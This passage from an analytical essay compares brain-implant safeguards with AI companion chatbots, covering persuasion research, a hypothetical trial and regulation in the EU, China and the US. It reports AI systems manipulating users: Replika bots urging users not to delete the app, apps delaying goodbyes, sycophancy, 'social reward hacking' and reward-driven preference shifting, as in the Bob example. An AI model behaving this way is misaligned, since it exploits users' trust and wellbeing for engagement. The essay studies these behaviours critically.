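An implant team treats a diagnosed illness, so it can check the marker against the patient's symptoms. If gamma power improves but the Hamilton score does not, the team knows that something is wrong. Most people who turn to a chatbot for comfort do so without a diagnosis or a stated goal. When Kirk and colleagues surveyed their trial participants, a third said they had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the previous year, mostly through general-purpose products such as ChatGPT. The warning that a good reading can hide a failure therefore applies more strongly to companions, because often nobody measures a separate outcome that would expose the failure. It applies less to a therapy chatbot such as Therabot, whose makers set out to relieve symptoms and measured them.

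A diagnosis also suggests where to stop. Mayberg stops once the depression has lifted. Many users of AI companions were never depressed, so a system that keeps trying to lift their mood has no such stopping point.

Much of the consent process for an implant concerns surgical risks, which don't apply to an app. But before surgery, patients also have to discuss what they want and what would count as going wrong. Users of AI companions rarely have that discussion, and many never decided to seek support from AI at all. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, cite an analysis of a Reddit community where most people had come to AI companionship unintentionally while using ordinary chatbots.

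Their own experiments suggest that choosing freely at the start offers limited protection. They asked 944 people whether they would rather share an emotional experience with a chatbot or a human stranger, then randomly assigned them to talk to one of them for five minutes. People rated the chatbot above the stranger only if they had preferred it beforehand. Of those who talked to the chatbot, 70 percent said they would pick AI next time, compared with 46 percent of those who talked to a human. The shift also appeared among people who had initially preferred a human. The researchers asked right after the conversation, so the effect may not last.

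### Calibration, scale and money

The San Francisco team spent ten days mapping one woman's brain, because another patient's marker and stimulation site might not have worked for her. A chatbot, however, can influence people it has no information about. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which language models argued for political positions with nearly 77,000 British adults. Giving a model information about the person added only 0.43 percentage points to its effect on average, and no method of personalization added more than 1 point. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, letting the chatbot draw on past conversations also had mostly no effect, although users noticed it. The warmer versions seemed more personalized even to people whose chatbot had no memory of past conversations.

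There is little evidence yet that AI companions influence users by learning each person's weak points. Calibrating to each user still matters for reading their state, because as students felt more stressed, a stress watch's score rose for some and fell for others.

A system that works without calibration can reach huge numbers of people at once. In one week of April 2025, ChatGPT had more than 2,000 times as many users as Medtronic's DBS therapy has had since 1987. Sharma and colleagues found signs that the user was severely vulnerable in roughly one in 300 conversations. At that rate, a service handling 30 million conversations a day would have 100,000 of them with severely vulnerable people. A badly chosen target would therefore do far more harm there than it could in an implant.

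Implant trials are too small to detect rare harms, but trials of AI companions can be large enough. If a new version of a chatbot harmed one user in 1,000, a company that randomly assigned 20,000 users to it would expect to find about 20 cases, provided it measured the harm.

We can learn less from implant research about commercial pressure. A device maker earns most of its money from selling the implant, and gains little from extra stimulation beyond an earlier battery replacement, but a companion's maker may earn more from every extra hour of use. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, quote Replika's chief executive on a companion that is always there and never criticizes: "how can you not fall in love with that?" Steinert and Friedrich mention a leaked Facebook document, according to which the company's algorithms could detect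 users' emotional states, so that advertisers would know when teenagers needed a "confidence boost". In most implant trials, researchers can assume that the operator wants the patient to recover, but that kind of assumption needs checking for a commercial companion.

### Stopping and supervision

Users can delete an app without surgery, and doing so does not end treatment for a severe illness. But Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues report that Replika chatbots have urged users not to delete the app, and that users have grieved when companies altered or closed their companions. At the end of the other Kirk team's month-long trial, 44 percent of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to their chatbot. Their odds of doing so were twice those of people who had talked to it only once. This is modest evidence of attachment, because some people say goodbye out of politeness and the researchers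 had not randomly assigned people to one conversation or a month of them.

Supervision is a bigger difference. A neurologist who talks to the patient can notice problems that no electrode detects, conclude that the stimulation is contributing to them, and turn it down. A companion's user may type about a failing marriage every evening, so the system has better information about the user's life than any implant. But these reports go only to the system whose effects are in question. If a developer has trained a companion to produce long sessions, that training does not favour advising the user to talk to it less.

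### What a person can do with words

Someone could still think the comparison misguided because a companion works through words, which people can weigh and reject. *The right to mental integrity in the age of neurotechnology* quotes Bublitz and Merkel's distinction between indirect interventions, which reach a person through the senses and pass through the mind, and direct ones, which reach the brain by another route. According to the paper, people who think this difference matters morally usually appeal to control, since we have most control over influences we consciously perceive.

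*Losing Meaning* applies the distinction to psychotherapy, where the patient's own faculties can affect the outcome. *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* argues that techniques that bypass reasoning make someone a "passive recipient" even with consent, whereas cognitive therapy and education usually require effort. In *Staying in the Loop*, Goering, Klein and colleagues worry that closed-loop stimulation may leave patients with no part in controlling their own moods. Someone talking to an AI companion, by contrast, reads every reply and can answer back.

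Friends try to change our feelings too. A friend who phones us after a break-up chooses her words to cheer us up, notices whether they work and tries something else if they don't. Nobody thinks this violates our agency, and it is not obvious why software that does the same would.

Experiments on political persuasion give this argument some support. Hackenburg and colleagues found that telling a model to use facts and evidence made it 27 percent more persuasive than just telling it to persuade, while some psychological techniques, such as moral reframing, did worse than the basic instruction. People seem to have responded to what looked like reasons. They can also resist persuasion when they know about it. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports two studies of 3,208 people in which a general warning that chatbots can be instructed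 to persuade helped protect against their influence. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that showing people the chatbot's purpose and exact instructions reduced persuasion on all 60 issues tested, although a label alone did little. The San Francisco patient could not have declined the effect of a six-second burst, even with a warning.

An AI companion works through words that its user can weigh, so if the user knows its purpose, it can respect their agency in a way that an implant's electrical current cannot. But using words does not guarantee this. *The Mystery of Mental Integrity* points out that speaking to people also changes their neural signalling, so the distinction between direct and indirect influence depends on what "direct" means. *When is coercive methadone therapy justified?* gives the example of randomized rewards in games and social media, which reach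 us through the senses but give us no reasons to weigh.

Even conversation can influence people by means other than reasons. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that talking to an AI system raised the share of people who signed real petitions by more than 10 percentage points. The versions of the conversation that taught people more also changed their opinions more, but they did not produce more signatures. A companion's soothing tone late at night may also work more like music than like argument. Whether a person can notice and assess an influence therefore matters more than whether it comes through language.

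### Hidden selection and words chosen for effect

Users see a reply but not how the system selected it, even when the system does none of the secret sensing that Wei and colleagues tested. Hackenburg and colleagues had a second model predict which of at least 12 possible replies would change the person's mind most, and sent only that one. The person could judge that reply but couldn't know that the system had discarded at least 11 others, or why. Selecting replies this way made two openly available models 2.3 percentage points more persuasive on average, though commercial models gained less.

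A good friend also chooses her words, but she normally avoids saying things she believes are false, and she sometimes tells us things we don't want to hear. In the same experiments, the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. This is a serious problem for the argument that conversation gives people reasons to weigh, because weighing reasons helps only if the information is sound. However, the researchers had told these models to persuade, and a companion told to comfort people might be more accurate.

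*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) examines behavior closer to that of companions. It found that advice from a sycophantic model made people less willing to repair a conflict with someone else, yet they rated its replies as better, trusted it more and said they were more likely to use it again. The sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or that person's point of view. Although users could reject anything the model wrote, they could not weigh a perspective it had left out.

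### When use changes what the user wants

Developers usually treat a person's goals as fixed. They find out what the person wants, train a system to provide it, and use the person's feedback to check the result. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues argue that a long relationship with an AI system can change both the goals and the feedback. They use the term "socioaffective alignment" for making a system serve human goals while accounting for this mutual influence. They call the corresponding failure "social reward hacking". It can happen without the developer or the user intending it, when a system uses social cues to shape the user in ways that improve its short-term score, such as ratings or conversation length, at the expense of the user's long-term well-being.

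Shi and colleagues found that preferences moved this way during the four-week ChatGPT trial by Fang, Liu and colleagues. Participants reported at the start and end whether they would discuss personal issues with AI and whether they would do so with a human, and they could say yes to both.

| Topic assigned for the daily conversation | Would choose AI | Would choose a human |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 32% → 43% | 83% → 72% |
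| Participant's choice | 25% → 34% | 81% → 75% |
| Non-personal | 20% → 19% | 83% → 82% |

Topics were assigned at random, so the personal conversations probably caused much of the shift. The researchers recorded stated preferences but didn't check whom participants later turned to. The shift may also have been reasonable. In the five-minute experiments, people who had wanted a human found the chatbot more supportive than they had expected, so they may have changed their minds because they learned from a good experience. The percentages alone aren't enough to tell whether participants learned or were manipulated.

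Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, explain why changing preferences make benefit hard to measure. In one of their examples, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob dislikes them, so he rates the first step at −100. But it turns him into a believer, and he rates each later step at +100. If doing nothing scores 0, then over H steps the system collects:

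−100 + 100(H − 1) = 100(H − 2)

A system that maximizes Bob's ratings as he gives them will therefore convert him whenever H is greater than 2. Every rating is sincere, but their total doesn't show that Bob did not want to be converted. An AI companion could similarly earn excellent ratings from a man who used to prefer phoning his sister to talking with it.

The obvious remedy is to choose one version of the person as the judge. Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards, including these five.

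| Whose preferences count | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person before use | A therapy chatbot keeps encouraging unhealthy thoughts that the user endorsed at the start |
| The person at each moment | Changing the person pays, as with Bob |
| The person at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| The person as they would have become without the system | The system gives up on helping the person improve beyond that |
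| Every version the person could become | Often only doing nothing satisfies them all |

All eight definitions of alignment either permit undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical. Having the system plan less far ahead does not solve the problem, because clickbait attracts clicks immediately and erodes trust only later. The reward values alone can't show whether a change is good either. If they described a man who hated exercise and came to love it, most people would approve. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a complete theory of whose preferences count.

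Implants raise the same problem, as the gambling patient showed, but clinicians can turn off the stimulation and ask again. No one can turn off a preference that a person has formed over months of conversation. The closest substitutes are to ask people what they want before they start using a companion, and to compare them later with people randomly assigned not to use one, though someone must still decide which changes count as harm.

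Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues suggest judging a relationship partly by whether it supports competence, autonomy and connection with others. This resembles an objective-list theory of welfare and raises the same dispute about who decides what belongs on the list. Sharma and colleagues ask whether a person's beliefs are accurate, and whether their value judgements and actions fit their own values. On this view, losing a skill need not count as harm, as when someone who uses satellite navigation forgets how to steer by the stars. The test of accurate beliefs is the most useful, because facts about the world do not change with the user's preferences.

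### Which lessons carry over

| Lesson from implants | Verdict for AI companions | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A system can reach its target while the person does worse | Carries over | Companions often lack a diagnosis or separate outcome that would expose the failure |
| Someone independent should regularly see the person | Carries over | The user's reports may reach only the system in question |
| Consent should cover what would count as going wrong | Carries over in part | There is no surgical risk, but many users drift into use and their preferences may change |
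| The person may be unable to detect or resist the action | Carries over in part | Users can read and reject words, but cannot see how the system selected them |
| Each person needs individual calibration | Carries over in part | Bodily signals need it, but persuasion works without it |
| Stopping can be harmful | Carries over in part | Deleting an app does not withdraw medical treatment, but attachment can make leaving painful |
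| Pausing the action lets someone ask the person again | Does not carry over | Preferences formed in conversation persist when the conversation stops |
| Trials are too small to detect rare harms | Does not carry over | Companies can randomly assign thousands of users |
| The operator can be presumed to want recovery | Does not carry over | A companion's maker may profit from longer use |

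## Safeguards from device trials and the rules for AI companions

Companion app makers don't have to adopt most of the protections used in brain stimulation research. In an implant trial, an ethics committee reviews the protocol, the device has a maximum output, and a person checks how the patient is doing independently of the device. App developers could easily copy some of these protections, but others would require a proper trial.

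### Seven protections and their equivalents in software

The San Francisco team limited stimulation to 300 bursts a day, whatever the marker showed. An affect-optimizing system needs a limit that the model cannot change, so separate software should enforce it. That software could cap unprompted messages and block certain replies, such as a plea to stay when the user says goodbye. But a cap on quantity protects less here than in an implant, because every burst was the same strength, while one message urging a user to stop speaking to a sister could do more damage than a hundred jokes. The developer therefore also has to limit what training rewards, for example by leaving session length out of the reward.

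Depression trials check the marker against a separately measured outcome, usually the Hamilton interview. For an AI companion, people outside the product team could ask a sample of users every few months about their sleep, relationships and plans. The developer must keep the answers out of training. Otherwise the answers become another marker, and the model may learn to talk users into giving good answers.

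The UCSF trial in bipolar II disorder includes periods of fixed and sham stimulation. An app can do something similar by withholding the user's readings from the model. Wei and colleagues, who secretly gave a chatbot people's heart and pupil data, recommend that products offer a mode that really does not use bodily signals and let users inspect how the signals affect replies. Researchers could use the same mode as a comparison.

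Reports from relatives are harder to copy. UCSF excludes people who live alone and have no prospect of a caregiver's support after they leave hospital, but such people may be among the keenest users of AI companions. A developer could invite users to name a friend who could report on them, and offer a call with a trained interviewer to those who have nobody to name. Users should be able to see the questions the friend is asked and withdraw permission. Otherwise, the friend could end up like the husband who secretly checked his wife's stimulator.

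Users could also agree on a target before they start, including how much time they want to spend and which changes should count as a warning. They should be able to tighten these terms at once but loosen them only after a delay of, say, three days. For the woman who stimulated herself all day, a delay would have respected her pleas for limits without making the limits permanent. The mental health experts whom Dongre and colleagues interviewed also wanted users to be told clearly at the start what a chatbot can and cannot do. They worried that users would treat a chatbot as a clinical authority if it contacted them because a wearable had detected stress.

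The off switch should have more than one setting, as it does for Medtronic's patients. If an app's users can only delete everything, they may put up with unwanted adaptation to keep the companion. They need separate controls for the sensing, the adaptation and the companion.

When the UCSF trial ends, participants choose between long-term follow-up and surgical removal of the device. The nearest equivalents for an AI companion are advance notice, a copy of past conversations and, where possible, an unchanging version that keeps running for a while.

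### A trial of a companion that lowers stress

Suppose an AI companion receives the stress score from a user's watch, and its developer has trained it to lower that score. A trial could have 3,000 adults wear the watch for six months and randomly assign them to three equal groups. One group would use this companion, another would use a version that doesn't receive the score and wasn't trained to lower it, and the third would have no companion.

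Each person should stay in one group throughout, because habits and preferences formed with a companion may persist after a switch. Researchers should tell both companion groups that the chatbot may use their readings, so that expectations are similar. In one of the four conditions Wei and colleagues tested, people similarly knew about the sensing but the chatbot received no data.

The trial measures four outcomes besides stress:

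- **Sleep**, from a diary, because the companion might learn to influence the watch's readings.
- **Relationships**, as the number of days a week with a meaningful conversation with a friend or relative. With permission, an interviewer also asks someone who knows the participant.
- **Goals**, from a list that each participant writes before the trial. At the end, an assessor who does not know the participant's group judges whether the participant has met at least half of them.
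- **Ability to stop**, from an agreed week off at the end. The app stays available, and the researchers count who returns early.

Before recruiting anyone, the investigators publish the largest acceptable loss on each outcome, unlike the ADAPT-PD investigators, who changed their margin afterwards. The adaptive version passes only if it lowers stress and the trial rules out a loss larger than the published limit on every other outcome. The hypothetical result below fails this test.

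| Outcome | No companion | Non-adaptive | Adaptive | Largest acceptable loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stress score (0–100) | 37 | 36 | 31 | Must improve |
| Sleep per night | 6.9 hours | 6.9 hours | 6.9 hours | 15 minutes |
| Days a week with a meaningful conversation | 4.1 | 4.0 | 3.4 | 0.5 days |
| Met at least half of their goals | 51% | 50% | 41% | 5 points |
| Returned early from the week off | – | 19% | 38% | 10 points |

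The companion lowered measured stress by 5 points compared with the non-adaptive version, which a product team might announce as a success. But its users also had 0.6 fewer days of meaningful conversation a week. If the standard deviation is 2 days, the 95 percent confidence interval for this loss is:

0.6 ± 1.96 × √(2²/1,000 + 2²/1,000) = 0.42 to 0.78 days

The trial can't rule out a loss of more than half a day, so the companion fails on relationships. It also fails on goals and on the ability to stop.

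The non-adaptive group did about as well as the group with no companion, so the adaptation probably caused the adaptive group's loss of contact with friends. The developer could remove the adaptation and keep the companion. If both companion groups had lost contact with friends, removing the adaptation would not have helped.

Some of these losses might be harmless, such as leaving a bad relationship or sensibly giving up a goal, so interviewers should ask why things changed. The researchers also have to follow people who stop using the app, since those it harmed may be the most likely to leave. Most recruits to the four-week trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab did not finish it. With 1,000 people per group, there would be only about one case of a severe harm that affects one user in 1,000, so the developer would still need to monitor harm after release.

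### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act has banned certain manipulative systems since 2 February 2025, according to the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*. The ban covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative and deceptive techniques, according to the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It applies only if the technique distorts a person's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and the resulting decision causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

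The AI Act's ban on manipulative AI can apply even if nobody intended the manipulation. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* give the example of a system that learns manipulative techniques because they earn good human feedback, as the chatbot trained by Williams and colleagues did. They also mention background audio that alters users' moods to the point that their behaviour causes significant harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

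It could be difficult to prove that a companion causes significant harm. A reply that delays a goodbye by a minute is manipulative but does little damage. Harm that builds up over a year of such replies might qualify, but a regulator would have to link it to the technique. A separate ban covers the exploitation of vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Loneliness is not listed, though a regulator might argue that it is a social situation.

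The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data. This covers a system that estimates sadness from a voice or face, but not one that estimates it from the meaning of typed messages. Employers and schools may not use emotion recognition except for medical or safety reasons. Since 2 August 2026, deployers elsewhere have had to tell people that such a system is operating. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), the Act does not require them to explain why, though data protection law may. Such a notice would have done little to reduce the confusion of Wei and colleagues' participants.

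The Act also classes emotion recognition systems as high-risk unless it bans them. heise online's *Brussels Orders Algorithms* reports that, under draft guidelines the Commission published in May 2026, this category includes smartwatch systems that detect feelings from data such as heart rate. The Act's preamble doesn't count physical states such as pain and fatigue as emotions, so a manufacturer might argue that a stress score measures a physical state instead.

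Makers of high-risk systems will have to keep identifying and reducing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights for as long as the systems are in use. If they make an emotion recognition system without applying recognised technical standards, an outside body will have to assess it. These duties don't apply yet. In June 2026, the European Parliament voted 423 to 57 for a law that postpones them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, according to its *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026). *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, confirms that the duty to tell people they are talking to an AI system was not postponed.

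### China's rules on human-like AI

China regulates AI companions more directly. Its *Interim Measures for the Administration of AI Anthropomorphic Interaction Services* (2026) took effect on 15 July 2026 and cover services that imitate a person's character and offer continuing emotional interaction. Providers may not flatter users into emotional dependence, damage their real relationships, or make replacing social contact a goal of the service. They also may not offer virtual partners or relatives to minors.

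The exit rule is the closest match to an implant safeguard. When a user asks to leave, the provider must stop the service promptly and may not prolong the conversation to keep them there. The rule would ban the delaying replies that De Freitas and colleagues found in five popular apps.

The limit on time is much weaker. Providers must remind users how long they have been using the service after every two hours of continuous use, so someone who talked to a companion for an hour and fifty minutes four times a day could spend more than seven hours with it and get no reminder. Providers must also warn users who show signs of dependence, but the Measures do not define those signs.

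One provision of the Measures requires a mood loop. When a provider finds that a user has extreme mood swings, it must promptly generate content that calms the user and encourages them to seek help. If the user's life or health is clearly in danger, the provider must also intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact. This could save lives, but the Measures give no way to tell extreme distress from ordinary grief, so a cautious provider may soothe grieving users who don't want it.

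China's rules require providers to file a safety assessment when they launch a service or reach a million registered or 100,000 monthly users. The assessment covers crisis handling, complaints and time spent on the service. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* (2026) points out that the assessment does not score emotional dependence separately. It also doesn't compare users with non-users. The maximum fine is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), which is very little for a large company, but regulators can also order a provider to stop the service.

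A separate Chinese regulation comes closer to the review that precedes an implant trial. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the March 2026 rules require ethics committees for AI work with ethical risks, and expert review for some high-risk work that affects people's behaviour, emotions or health.

### The United States and UNESCO

American laws on AI companions focus on disclosure, suicide and children. California's SB 243 requires operators to say that a companion is AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and to have protocols that prevent it from producing content about suicide or self-harm. Operators must also remind users they know are minors to take a break every three hours. New York has similar rules on disclosure and suicidal thoughts. From January 2027, Oregon and Washington will also restrict some manipulative tactics towards minors, including messages that simulate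 abandonment. Just Security finds no American statute that protects adults from companions designed to create dependence.

Colorado, California, Montana and Connecticut have extended privacy protections to neural data, but these laws add little to the rules for AI companions. California defines neural data as information from measuring the activity of the nervous system, and excludes anything inferred from non-neural information. The gamma power recorded in the San Francisco patient's amygdala would count, but a chatbot's estimate of a user's mood from their messages would not, even if it were a more accurate measure of mood.

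The FDA regulates a product according to its intended use. A chatbot sold to treat depression is a medical device, and the agency can demand evidence that it works. One sold for relaxation or companionship usually falls outside that review, so developers have a reason to avoid medical claims even if many of their users are depressed. In November 2025, an FDA advisory committee discussed generative AI devices for mental health, using a hypothetical chatbot for adults with depression as an example. The agency had not authorised any such device at that time.

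UNESCO's member states adopted a *Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology* in November 2025. It calls for explicit consent and transparency, and advises against non-therapeutic use in children. It is not binding, and it mainly concerns technology that measures or alters the nervous system, so it offers little protection to someone who types messages to an AI companion.

The table compares the binding rules with the seven safeguards.

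| Safeguard | EU AI Act | China | US state companion laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard limit on the action | No | Reminder every two hours, but no cap | Break reminders for minors in California |
| Separate measure of welfare | No, though makers of high-risk systems must assess risks from December 2027 | No, though providers report usage and complaints | No |
| Comparison with a fixed or sham version | No | No | No |
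| Reports from relatives | No | No, though providers contact them in emergencies | No |
| Target agreed with the user | No | No, though some goals are banned | No |
| Off switch | For whoever oversees a high-risk system, from December 2027 | Yes, without delaying tactics | No general right |
| Care after the service ends | No | Notice only | No |

None of these laws requires a developer to show that users' lives go as well with the system as without it. The FDA could ask for a controlled trial of a product sold as treatment, but the trial's main outcome would probably be symptoms.

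### When a companion disappears

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a newer model in ChatGPT, and many users protested that they had lost a companion. The company restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days, then retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026 with about two weeks' notice. OpenAI said in its announcement that 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day, which amounts to hundreds of thousands of people in a service with hundreds of millions of users.

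OpenAI had once had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o because it made the model too flattering. Replacing such a model may hurt users at the time even if it is good for them in the long run. Nobody appears to have followed a representative group of GPT-4o's users through the change, so most of the evidence comes from public protests, which can't show how many people were badly affected or for how long.

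China's new rules caused a similar loss on the day they took effect. According to Just Security, the country's two largest AI apps, Doubao and Qwen, shut down their customised personas after about ten days' notice. Some users had modelled a persona on a dead relative or partner, and they lost the imitation of that person's voice as well. The Measures require notice but set no minimum period. Clinicians would not normally stop an effective depression treatment for every patient on the same day. A regulator that considers dependence dangerous has a particular reason to require companies to withdraw personas gradually.

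Patients lost technical support when their implant makers closed. If a companion's maker fails and another company buys the app, users may keep their companions, but the new operator could hold their old conversations and retrain the characters towards a different target. A user who agreed a target with one company needs that agreement to bind the next, or at least a chance to leave and delete everything before the new company takes over. China's Measures let users copy and delete their conversations, and generally forbid providers from passing them to third parties without consent.

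### Cost, paternalism and privacy

In a trial like the one above, giving each of the 3,000 participants a $150 watch and $150 for their time would alone cost $900,000. That is less than a dollar per user for a service with a million users, but it could bankrupt a small developer. Regulators could require full trials only for services above a certain size, as China does with some of its safety assessments. Smaller developers would still have to provide an easy exit and a non-adaptive mode, which cost far less.

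Strict rules for large companies may also push users to smaller ones. Just Security reports that smaller Chinese apps kept running after the biggest platforms removed their personas. Users who moved to those apps may now have less protection.

A six-month trial would also be too slow, because OpenAI updated GPT-4o about every ten weeks and would have replaced the tested model before the trial ended. Developers could test the training target and the limits in full, then run shorter checks on each update. Similarly, under the AI Act, high-risk systems that keep learning after sale need no new assessment for changes that the provider specified in advance. But the shorter checks would need to test the whole system, because the sycophantic GPT-4o update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone.

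Fixed limits for adults are the safeguard most open to the charge of paternalism. Someone who is housebound may reasonably prefer five hours with a companion to five hours of television, and someone else may want fewer social obligations. A regulator that counts every lost conversation as harm imposes its own view of a good life. Letting participants say at the start how much each outcome matters to them would reduce this problem, as would letting users raise their own limits after a delay. Other safeguards, such as requiring a companion to let users leave or switch off its sensing, give people more choice.

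Users need not lose their companion if a trial fails, either. In the hypothetical result, the non-adaptive version did no measurable harm, so a regulator could ban only the stress-lowering adaptation.

Measuring users' welfare requires information about their friendships, sleep and ambitions, which may be more sensitive than their stress scores. A trial needs this information from only a few thousand volunteers, and an independent group could hold it and delete it afterwards. Constant monitoring is more intrusive. To meet China's duty to respond to crises, a provider has to watch everyone's conversations for signs of distress and keep emergency contact details. Using volunteers would spare other users that kind of scrutiny, but the people who most value their privacy would probably not volunteer, so the trial would reveal least about them.
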